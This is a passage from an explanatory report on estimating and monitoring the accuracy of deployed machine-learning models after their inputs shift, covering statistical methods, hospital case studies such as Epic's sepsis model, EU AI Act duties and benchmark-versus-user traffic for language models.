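Confident mistakes on new inputs upset this balance. Suppose the classifier's confidence is above the threshold for every pasted log, perhaps because the logs contain phrases such as "login failed". Even if the method correctly counts the errors in all other messages, 7.6 per hundred live messages, it misses the 3.0 per hundred that occur in logs. It therefore estimates 92.4% accuracy, when the true figure is 89.4%.

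In most of their tests on images and text, Garg and colleagues' estimates were within 5 points of the true accuracy on average. The exceptions were mainly tests with broad classes, in which the researchers could include subtypes that were absent from the training data. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Set of classes | Familiar subtypes | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
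| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

The estimates were worse for new subtypes in all four sets. Low coverage can therefore be a useful warning that an accuracy estimate may be unreliable, even when coverage predicts accuracy poorly.

A model's confidence can also stop indicating which of its answers are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite imagery on increasingly degraded images. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As the images got worse, the benefit fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, setting those predictions aside lowered accuracy.

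*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts confidence separately for each class, because class imbalance often makes overconfidence worse. The paper's tool also estimates measures other than accuracy, such as the F1 score. Without live labels, an operator still cannot confirm that the adjusted confidences are right for a new kind of input.

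### Agreement between models

When two models give different answers to the same input, at least one of them is wrong. An operator can train the same kind of network twice, with different random settings, and estimate the error rate from how often the two disagree. Garg and colleagues found that this estimate was off by 4.8 points for newly collected small photographs and by 24.4 points for digits from other collections.

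Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a better use for agreement. Miller and colleagues had shown that models' accuracies before and after a shift often lie close to a straight line, but finding the line required live labels. Baek and colleagues discovered that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows almost the same line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so an operator can proceed as follows:

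1. Take several networks and measure how often each pair agrees, first on held-out data and then on live inputs.
2. Plot the two rates against each other, on the scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and fit a straight line.
3. Use the line to convert a model's held-out accuracy into an estimate of its live accuracy.

For satellite images from later years, the fitted line was:

s(live agreement) = 0.954 × s(held-out agreement) − 0.121

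Here, s is the stretching function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a model with 60% held-out accuracy, the line gives a live accuracy of 54.8%. The line through the models' true accuracies gives 53.1%, so the estimate is 1.7 points too high.

A refined version also uses the model's agreement with each of the others, and needs at least three models. The next table compares its average error, in percentage points, with that of the other methods. R² measures how well a straight line fits the agreement rates, and is 1 for a perfect fit.

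| Live inputs | R² | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Wildlife from new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |

The method was less accurate on the last two sets, but operators can see the poor fit without live labels and treat it as a warning. Confidence thresholds provide no such check. Training extra networks takes a lot of compute, but versions saved during a single training run also worked, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two sets of new photographs. The two lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests or logistic regression, which are common in credit scoring and fraud detection.

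Even with a good fit, a change in the correct answers can lower accuracy while the models agree as often as before.

Shared mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to eight of them. They disagree on only four questions, so estimating the error rate from plain disagreement gives 4% instead of 10%.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When both were wrong, two models guessing at random would pick the same option a third of the time, but one pair of related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to have more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time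 on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

### Correcting an automatic judge with an audit sample

If people can label some live inputs, an operator does not have to assume anything about how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones. Suppose they check the model's answers to 500 randomly chosen inputs and find 50 wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, and the margin at 95% confidence is:

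Margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) / number of labels)

The resulting margin of error is ±2.6 percentage points. The help-desk company would get a similar margin around its true live error of 10.6%, enough to show that errors have risen well above the held-out rate of 5.4%. Halving the margin would take four times as many labels.

An automatic judge can make the estimate more precise. The judge is usually a language model that marks each answer right or wrong. It is cheap enough to run on all traffic, but it makes mistakes. A technique called prediction-powered inference uses the audit sample to correct for them:

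Estimated error = judge's error rate on all traffic + (true error rate − judge's error rate) on the audit sample

Suppose the judge marks 6% of all answers wrong. In the audit sample, it marks 30 of 500 answers wrong (6%), while people mark 50 wrong (10%). The estimated error rate is 6% + (10% − 6%) = 10%.

The margin depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. Suppose the judge missed 25 real errors and marked five correct answers wrong, so that they disagree on 30 items, or 6%. The gap between truth and judge is then +1 for 25 items, −1 for five and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.0584, compared with 0.09 for the human labels themselves. The margin falls from ±2.6 to ±2.1 points, which would take about 770 labels without the judge. (This assumes so much traffic that chance hardly affects the judge's overall rate.)

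A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. If its marks differed from people's on 12% of items, with the same average gap of 4 points, the margin would be ±3.0. The operator can avoid this by multiplying the judge's marks by a weight in both parts of the formula. A weight of zero removes the judge from the estimate. For this poor judge, the best weight is about 0.25, which brings the margin back to about ±2.6.

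The correction works even if nobody knows what the judge gets wrong. In a constructed example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a student compares two system prompts using a judge that favours longer answers. One prompt produces shorter text, so the judge's scores are misleading, but the student can correct them without discovering the cause.

Shared mistakes are also less damaging here than in methods based on agreement. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated several judges that failed together on about 8% of items. The estimates remained valid because their validity depends on random audits, not on the judges' accuracy.

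The messages to audit therefore need to be chosen at random. If people audit only the messages that customers complain about, the correction will reflect those messages rather than live traffic. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that more labels can even be harmful when an operator uses them to choose between two models. If bias in how the messages were selected outweighs the true difference in accuracy between the models, each extra label makes the wrong choice more likely.

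Inputs can have different chances of being selected for labeling, as long as the operator knows those chances and weights the labels accordingly, as with samples for rare classes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends more human reviews for the types of item on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

The human labels also have to be accurate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found measurable differences between a single reviewer's labels and the majority label from three reviewers. The formula treats human labels as correct, so it cannot remove human error.

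An audit of all traffic is also imprecise for small groups. About 100 of the help-desk company's 500 audited messages would be in Spanish, and the margin around their 20% error rate would be ±7.8 points. The company could use coverage to decide which groups need extra labels.

### Alarms that remain valid under daily checks

A company that audits its traffic every day needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Suppose the model's error rate stays at the highest level the company will accept, and each day the company runs a separate test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

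Checking a model's accuracy repeatedly can cause too many false alarms, even when each check uses all the labels collected so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of up to 1,000 yes/no results with a true average of 60%. They calculated a lower limit designed to exceed the true average, which would be a false alarm, only 10% of the time. The limit met that target when they checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked repeatedly as results came in, the share of streams with a false alarm soon rose above 10%.

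The company could divide its 5% allowance among the daily tests, but this makes real problems harder to detect. It also wastes information, because tests on pooled data share most of their labels.

Some tests remain valid however often the company checks the results. One of them works like a bet. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 10%. The company starts with an imaginary £1, doubles it after every wrong answer and multiplies it by 8/9 after every correct one. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that the money ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the company can check every day and raise an alarm if it does. If the error rate rises to 20%, the money typically reaches £20 after about 70 labels.

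Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits built on similar principles. Their monitor calculates an upper limit for the held-out error rate and a lower limit for the average live error rate. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. One version stays valid if live traffic keeps changing. The monitor needs live labels, but they can arrive late.

In one experiment, the researchers altered images of handwritten digits by moving and distorting the digits, adding motion blur, or adding zigzag lines, and set the tolerance at 10 points. Only moving and distorting the digits consistently harmed the classifier, although this change arguably looks the least harmful to a person. The monitor did not consistently raise alarms for the other two changes. A test for input shift might have detected all three.

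The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed problems. In a simulation with 1,000 held-out examples, the upper limit was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance was 5 points. With the same allowances, the help-desk company's alarm would require strong evidence that live error exceeded 5.4 + 2.5 + 5 = 12.9%, so an increase to 10.6% would probably never trigger it.

Averaging over the whole period since launch also slows detection. After 90 days at 5% error, a sudden rise to 20% would take another 45 days to bring the average up to 10%. The company could start a new test every day and raise an alarm as soon as any of them did. But with a 5% false alarm rate per test, the average time to the first false alarm would only be guaranteed to be at least 20 days. A 0.1% rate would raise that minimum to 1,000 days, but the tests would take longer to detect a real problem.

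Small changes are especially hard to detect. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring detected a concept shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

An automatic judge can make these alarms faster. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the correction for a judge's mistakes with a limit that is valid at every step. In the paper's experiments, each step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. The judge answered all 16, and the monitor compared the judge's answers with the deployed model's.

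| Experiment | Error passes the limit | Alarm with judge and labels | Alarm with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The judge shortened the delay by about 20% for images and 12% for the language model. A method that used no live labels raised no alarm during the image experiment.

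In the second experiment, the deployed model, Qwen2-VL-2B, was a small language model that answered questions on general knowledge, medicine and other subjects. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that a larger model from the same family had answered incorrectly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller and weaker judge.

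Those figures come from a version that adjusts the judge's weight using recent labels. With the weight fixed at 1, the alarms came at steps 461 and 528. If the judge is inaccurate, a fixed weight can make monitoring slower than using labels alone, while the adjustable version performed about as well as labels alone.

The savings are modest, partly because adding and subtracting the judge's marks widens the range of possible values at each step, which makes the limit more cautious. The experiments also allowed a total false alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter setting would delay the alarms further.

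### Reproducing live faults on labelled data

An alarm can signal that errors have increased without identifying the cause or what to repair. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates changes in the users from faults in the software that prepares the model's inputs. Its main example is a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers won't renew. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software cannot match some users to their listening records and enters zeros, which has no effect on whether they leave.

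A change in user behaviour and a failure to match records can produce the same recorded inputs, but they require different estimates of the model's performance. In a trial, researchers estimated the F1 score by reweighting old labelled data to match the new inputs. The estimate was off by 0.01 when users had changed their behaviour and by 0.16 when records had failed to match. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

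Their method reproduces both kinds of change on labelled data from an earlier period:

1. Use the software's own records to identify faults, such as failed matches or outdated data.
2. Introduce the same faults into the labelled data. If ages are missing for 60% of live users, for example, remove ages at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the labelled data so that inputs unaffected by the faults are distributed as they are in live traffic.
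4. Run the model on the result and score it against the known labels to estimate current performance.
5. Repeat the test without one of the faults. The change in the score is the estimated gain from repairing it.

The researchers added faults to real datasets and tested the method on them. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of estimates of accuracy and of the gain from a repair when values were missing. The TableShift row covers 12 datasets.

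| Dataset | Accuracy, assuming no change | Accuracy, reweighting only | Accuracy, full method | Repair gain, assuming none | Repair gain, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 3.38 | 2.55 | 1.70 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Subscriptions | 13.45 | 4.87 | 2.95 | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| Loan defaults | 6.71 | 1.80 | 1.46 | 2.62 | 0.81 |

The full method was not always the best, since assuming no change gave a smaller error for the F1 score on loan defaults (2.90 against 3.39). These tests assumed that the operator had identified every added fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the estimates became less accurate as more of the faults went unidentified.

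The researchers then simulated 12 weeks of the subscription service with five faults in the data. The size of a fault was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In week 6, many user profiles failed to match, but fixing this would have gained little. Repairing a faulty conversion of payment types would have helped most. In week 12, replacing outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more of the people about to leave.

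The method did not detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. The added faults did not cause the fall, and the researchers did not establish what did. Labels here arrive after 37 days, and auditing a sample would not have revealed the problem sooner, because no reviewer can know whether a customer will renew.

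## Field studies of deployed prediction systems and their operators

Hospitals can eventually check many of a model's predictions, because patients recover or die and doctors record their findings. Medicine therefore offers some of the best evidence on whether a change in live inputs leads to more errors. Some studies followed a model while hospital staff were using it. Others ran a model on old records in date order, which shows how accurate it would have been but not how staff would have reacted.

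Many of these studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. At each step, they compared 500 recent images with 500 earlier ones, using maximum mean discrepancy on both the images and a classifier's outputs. The classifier checked each X-ray for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, and a program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

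The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, barely changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect a change in the inputs. The same result shows that input monitoring can mislead an operator who wants to predict errors, because the test detected an obvious change in the patients without any measurable loss of accuracy.

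The stable average does not rule out harm. The program that extracted the labels predates the pandemic and has no category for COVID-19, so the score could not measure whether the classifier recognised the disease. Averages can also conceal changes in individual findings. When the researchers simulated a larger share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some findings changed more.

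The input test was also more sensitive to some changes in the patient mix than to others. With 4,000 images in each set, it detected extra patients aged 18 to 35 when the researchers replaced 5% of the sample with them, but it detected extra patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. With 500 images in each set, it never detected an increase in the share of men. A small radiology provider may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

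Kore and colleagues also suggest using input monitoring to check that an audit sample still matches the patients. Suppose a hospital audits 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, and 8% of the men's alerts and 20% of the women's are false. The overall false-alert rate in the audit is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of alerts, the true rate is 18.8%, but an audit with the old quotas still gives 9.2%.

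A monitor can raise an alarm over a harmless change because the classifier doesn't use much of what the monitor measures. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied two public X-ray classifiers in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 numbers and calculates its diagnoses from them. For the five diagnoses in the study, 1,019 of the 1,024 independent directions in which these numbers can vary have no effect on the answer. When the researchers altered the numbers along such a direction, every diagnosis stayed the same. A monitor that compared the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that compared the outputs raised none.

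The researchers also altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation. The monitor of internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much the probabilities worsened, but a measure based on the internal numbers best predicted losses in AUROC and F1, so the right monitor depends on which errors matter. Neither classifier had reached the researchers' minimum AUROC of 0.75 on this dataset, so the rankings may not hold for models good enough for clinical use.

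### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of health-record software, sells a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

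Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis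 detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when a later Michigan study tested it with only the data recorded before patients received treatment or medical tests.

This fault is closest to concept shift, because the same patient record could have one correct answer in Epic's data and another in Michigan's, although nothing had changed over time. It could occur without an input shift or a broken data pipeline. If Epic had trained the model on Michigan's own patients but labelled them the same way, coverage would have been almost complete, and the model would still have followed the doctors.

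Differences between patients may explain another part of the shortfall. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. An operator could detect some of those differences in the inputs. But the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, and more training examples would not necessarily solve that. None of these accounts gives a coverage figure, so the exact contribution of poor coverage is unknown. The main fault lay in the labels, so coverage could probably have predicted only a minor part of the shortfall.

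The start of the pandemic brought an input shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted a sepsis model's alerts before and during the first wave. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. That is about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported that they could not cope. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts were probably correct. The reported figures do not show how many were false.

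Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. In the table, each system's alert threshold is the score that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

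| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | False positive rate | Precision | Threshold score | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | 14 | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | 29 | 15.4% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | 37 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | 35 | 20.0% |

The base rate of sepsis explains much of the low precision. MetroHealth had the lowest false positive rate, yet four out of five of its alerts were false because sepsis was so rare there. With Oregon's sepsis rate and the same error rates, its precision would have been about 51%. A shortage of local examples is unlikely to explain the low precision, because every system had supplied examples of its own.

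The last column reflects a gap in the data. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed almost a third of the sepsis cases. The AUROC describes only the remaining patients. The size of the gap depends on how fast a hospital draws and processes blood.

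The new version of Epic's model had a higher AUROC than the old one at all four systems. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the local data, because Epic also changed the labels, the type of model and the tuning.

### A risk score for US veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to estimate which patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. It trained the algorithm on 2016 records and began using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for about 5.5 million veterans in December of each year and compared them with what happened next. The table shows results for the highest-scoring tenth of patients, using the paper's counts.

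| Scores from December | Admitted or died within 90 days | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 48% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 48% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 47% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 50% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 48% | 14.3% |

The algorithm's precision fell by 4 percentage points between 2016 and 2020, and its higher false positive rate led to about 18,000 more false alarms. Kolla and colleagues link the decline to changes in the inputs and in the outcome rate, and their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. The algorithm flags the top tenth, or 100 of every 1,000 veterans. In 2016, about 38 of every 1,000 were later admitted or died, and the algorithm had flagged 18 of them. By 2020, only about 30 had such an outcome. If the algorithm had still caught 48% of them, it would have found about 14, a precision of 14.4%. The lower base rate therefore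 accounts for nearly the whole decline, and the algorithm ranked veterans about as well as before.

Changes in the inputs are a weaker explanation. The researchers found large shifts in 19 inputs, including hospital visits, telephone appointments and laboratory results, but performance declined just as much when they removed those inputs and retrained the algorithm. The timing also fits poorly, because about two thirds of the fall in precision occurred between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, while most of the input shifts came in the following year. The outcomes for the December 2019 scores date from the next 90 days, most of which passed before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals.

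Kolla and colleagues did not measure concept shift, so the reason for the lower base rate is unknown. Fewer veterans may have been seriously ill, or hospitals may have admitted fewer people with the same symptoms. The second would be a concept shift. The veterans' average age stayed at 62, and the share of women rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%, so a coverage measure based on such characteristics would have given no reason to expect the decline.

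The false alarms also distorted the administration's measure of how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among the flagged veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither died nor were admitted within 90 days rose from 61% to 69% between the 2018 and 2020 scores.

### Fewer tests and different hospitals

In some hospitals, the records change even though the patients stay the same. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) replayed the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals through a model that predicts death within two weeks. They looked for shifts in the model's outputs without using labels, then checked the outcomes.

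Two of the hospitals had switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. At another, the numbers of tests for heart failure and for blood clots had fallen. The monitor detected both reductions, and each made the model perform worse for some patients. AUROC fell by 0.12 for those with respiratory disease.

A drop in testing can cause an input shift and a concept shift at once. If doctors order a clotting test only when they suspect a clot, a missing result suggests a lower risk of one. If the hospital then cuts back on testing, a missing result becomes much weaker evidence, so patients with the same record now have a different risk. A broken connection to the laboratory could leave the same gaps in the records.

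The same study provides better evidence that coverage predicts performance. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did worse at academic ones. For patients aged 65 or over, AUROC fell by 0.05. Coverage could explain the asymmetry if academic hospitals see nearly all the kinds of patient that community hospitals see, but not the reverse. The study did not measure coverage, so this explanation is untested.

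A model can still perform well on a narrower mix of patients than it was trained on, provided the training data includes those patients. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery. Its developers trained it on both inpatients and outpatients, and the hospital used it for inpatients. The drop in AUROC was statistically significant but modest, and performance remained high.

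### Models that age without a sudden change

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models age outside clinical prediction as well. They applied four types of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairings of model type and dataset, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on one year of data and dividing its squared error at a later date by its squared error at the start. Quality declined with age in 91% of the pairings.

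Vela and colleagues chose datasets in which the predicted quantity never changed abruptly. Even so, some models worked well for a long time and then failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year, while a linear model stayed accurate. Both models had the same training and test data, so coverage could not explain the difference. The researchers conclude that changes in the data alone cannot explain such failures and are not enough for an operator to decide when to retrain.

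Smooth data can still leave the training range. A share price that rises steadily soon exceeds every price in the training year, and a random forest, one of the four types of model, cannot predict a value above the highest in its training data. Some of the failures may therefore be due to poor coverage. Others may be due to concept shift, since the link between the inputs and the outcome can also change gradually. The 91% figure shows that ageing is common across these datasets, but it does not measure how often each cause was responsible.

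### Alarms that nobody acts on

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in areas such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. The success of a deployment depended on how quickly the team could try out changes, how well it checked them, and how carefully it kept track of versions. The engineers evaluated models in stages as they released them, then watched for drops in performance. This approach relies more on finding failures quickly than on predicting them from the training data. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) also draws on interviews with 18 engineers, and its title reflects the same attitude.

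Interviews can show how engineers work, but not how often an alarm is correct, and the samples are small. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, held between December 2024 and March 2025, about turning prototypes into products. InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) reports on a panel about AI agents, where speakers warned of silent failures and of significant errors caused by drifting embeddings. These accounts show that operators worry about changing inputs, but comparing alarms with errors would provide stronger evidence.

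Alerts about individual hospital patients pose a related problem. For the second Epic model, Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of those left would still be false.

Alarms about the model can have the same imbalance. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in 2% of weeks and a monitor detects 80% of them, but harmless changes also trigger an alarm in 10% of the other weeks. Only about one alarm in seven then indicates a harmful shift. After investigating several false alarms in a row, a team may well ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

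An alarm is also hard to act on if it does not identify a cause. Kore and colleagues note that no trustworthy automatic method can explain a detected shift, and they want hospitals to decide in advance how staff should respond. They suggest using an alarm to trigger a new test with fresh labels, which avoids constant labelling but leaves some concept shifts undetected. Okunola, in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, adds that many health systems lack the staff and equipment for routine monitoring.

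Even direct evidence of errors does not always lead to action. According to Epic's figures, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using its first model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results.

### What auditors and laws require

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a catalogue for people who build or audit AI systems, published by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems. Its chapter on reliability covers normal operation, robustness, errors and uncertainty, with a separate part on controlling change over time. The chapter includes measures for the data and measures during operation. According to the catalogue, quality criteria depend heavily on the application, which is a good reason not to set one minimum level of coverage for every system.

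The European Union's AI Act sets similar requirements for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system, but the Act sets no numerical minimum for coverage. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life.

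These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Toronto study offers some support for requiring representative data. When Subasri and colleagues trained on all seven hospitals together, AUROC rose by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. But the gain at community hospitals was slightly larger, at 0.05, when the initial training used only community data. As the researchers added more community data, the model got steadily worse at academic hospitals, and it performed best at one hospital when they left out another hospital's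 data. These findings suggest that it is better to match training data to the place of use than to include data from as many places as possible.

The evidence for monitoring after release is strongest where operators check outcomes. Checking outcomes exposed the faults in the sepsis model and the decline in the veterans' risk score, and input measures alone would probably have missed the main cause of both. Kolla and colleagues call for regular audits of both performance and shifts in the patient mix, similar to the safety checks on medicines after approval. According to Okunola, US and European authorities stress the need for monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance.

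A requirement to monitor inputs would be easier to justify if acting on the alarms improved accuracy. In Toronto, Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after a detected shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They also report that retraining after a shift raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with never updating the model. That figure is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. The result also comes from replayed records, and the researchers chose the retraining schedule and alarm threshold that worked best.

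## What the live traffic of language models has revealed

Hospitals can compare live inputs with the records used to train a model. Developers of chat models seldom publish such a comparison, although how rare a fact is in the training data helps predict errors. They usually compare live traffic with their evaluation sets, to check whether test scores reflect performance on what users ask, or with traffic from an earlier model, to check whether the inputs have changed. Neither comparison measures training-data coverage. But OpenAI has used earlier traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then checked the forecasts after release, which provides rare evidence on how much changes in inputs matter.

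### Benchmark questions and user questions

For *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) collected about 6,000 questions on climate change that people had asked chatbots. Half came from ClimateQ&A, a specialised service used by the French public, and the rest from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared all of these questions with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. A language model labelled every question by its topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer they expected.

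The three collections of user questions covered very similar topics, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical proportions. The benchmark's share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher than in the user collections, and it had almost no questions on climate policy or the move to clean energy. About 60% of its questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. Users also tended to want paragraphs and lists, while the benchmark mostly required brief statements, single values or multiple-choice answers.

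Giving some topics more weight would not fix the benchmark. When Liu and colleagues looked only at questions on atmospheric science, the differences in purpose and form remained. Reweighting also can't account for requests for advice that have no counterpart in the benchmark, because there are no scores for them to reweight. Pasted logs were missing from the help-desk company's held-out set in the same way.

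The study covers one benchmark, ClimaQA, which tests graduate-level science and may not have been meant to represent the public's questions. The users had agreed to share their conversations, and most wrote in English. The results show that a ClimaQA score measures performance on only a small part of what people ask. The researchers did not test how well models answered the users' questions, so the study does not establish that models get the rest wrong.

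Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark requests had an average sentence-embedding similarity of 0.19 to one another and 0.055 to the user messages. A method based on word counts gave nearly the same result.

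That gap is not necessarily a fault. The researchers acknowledge that a set of attacks could be far from ordinary use but close to real attacks. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks, and they know of none.

### How Clio groups conversations

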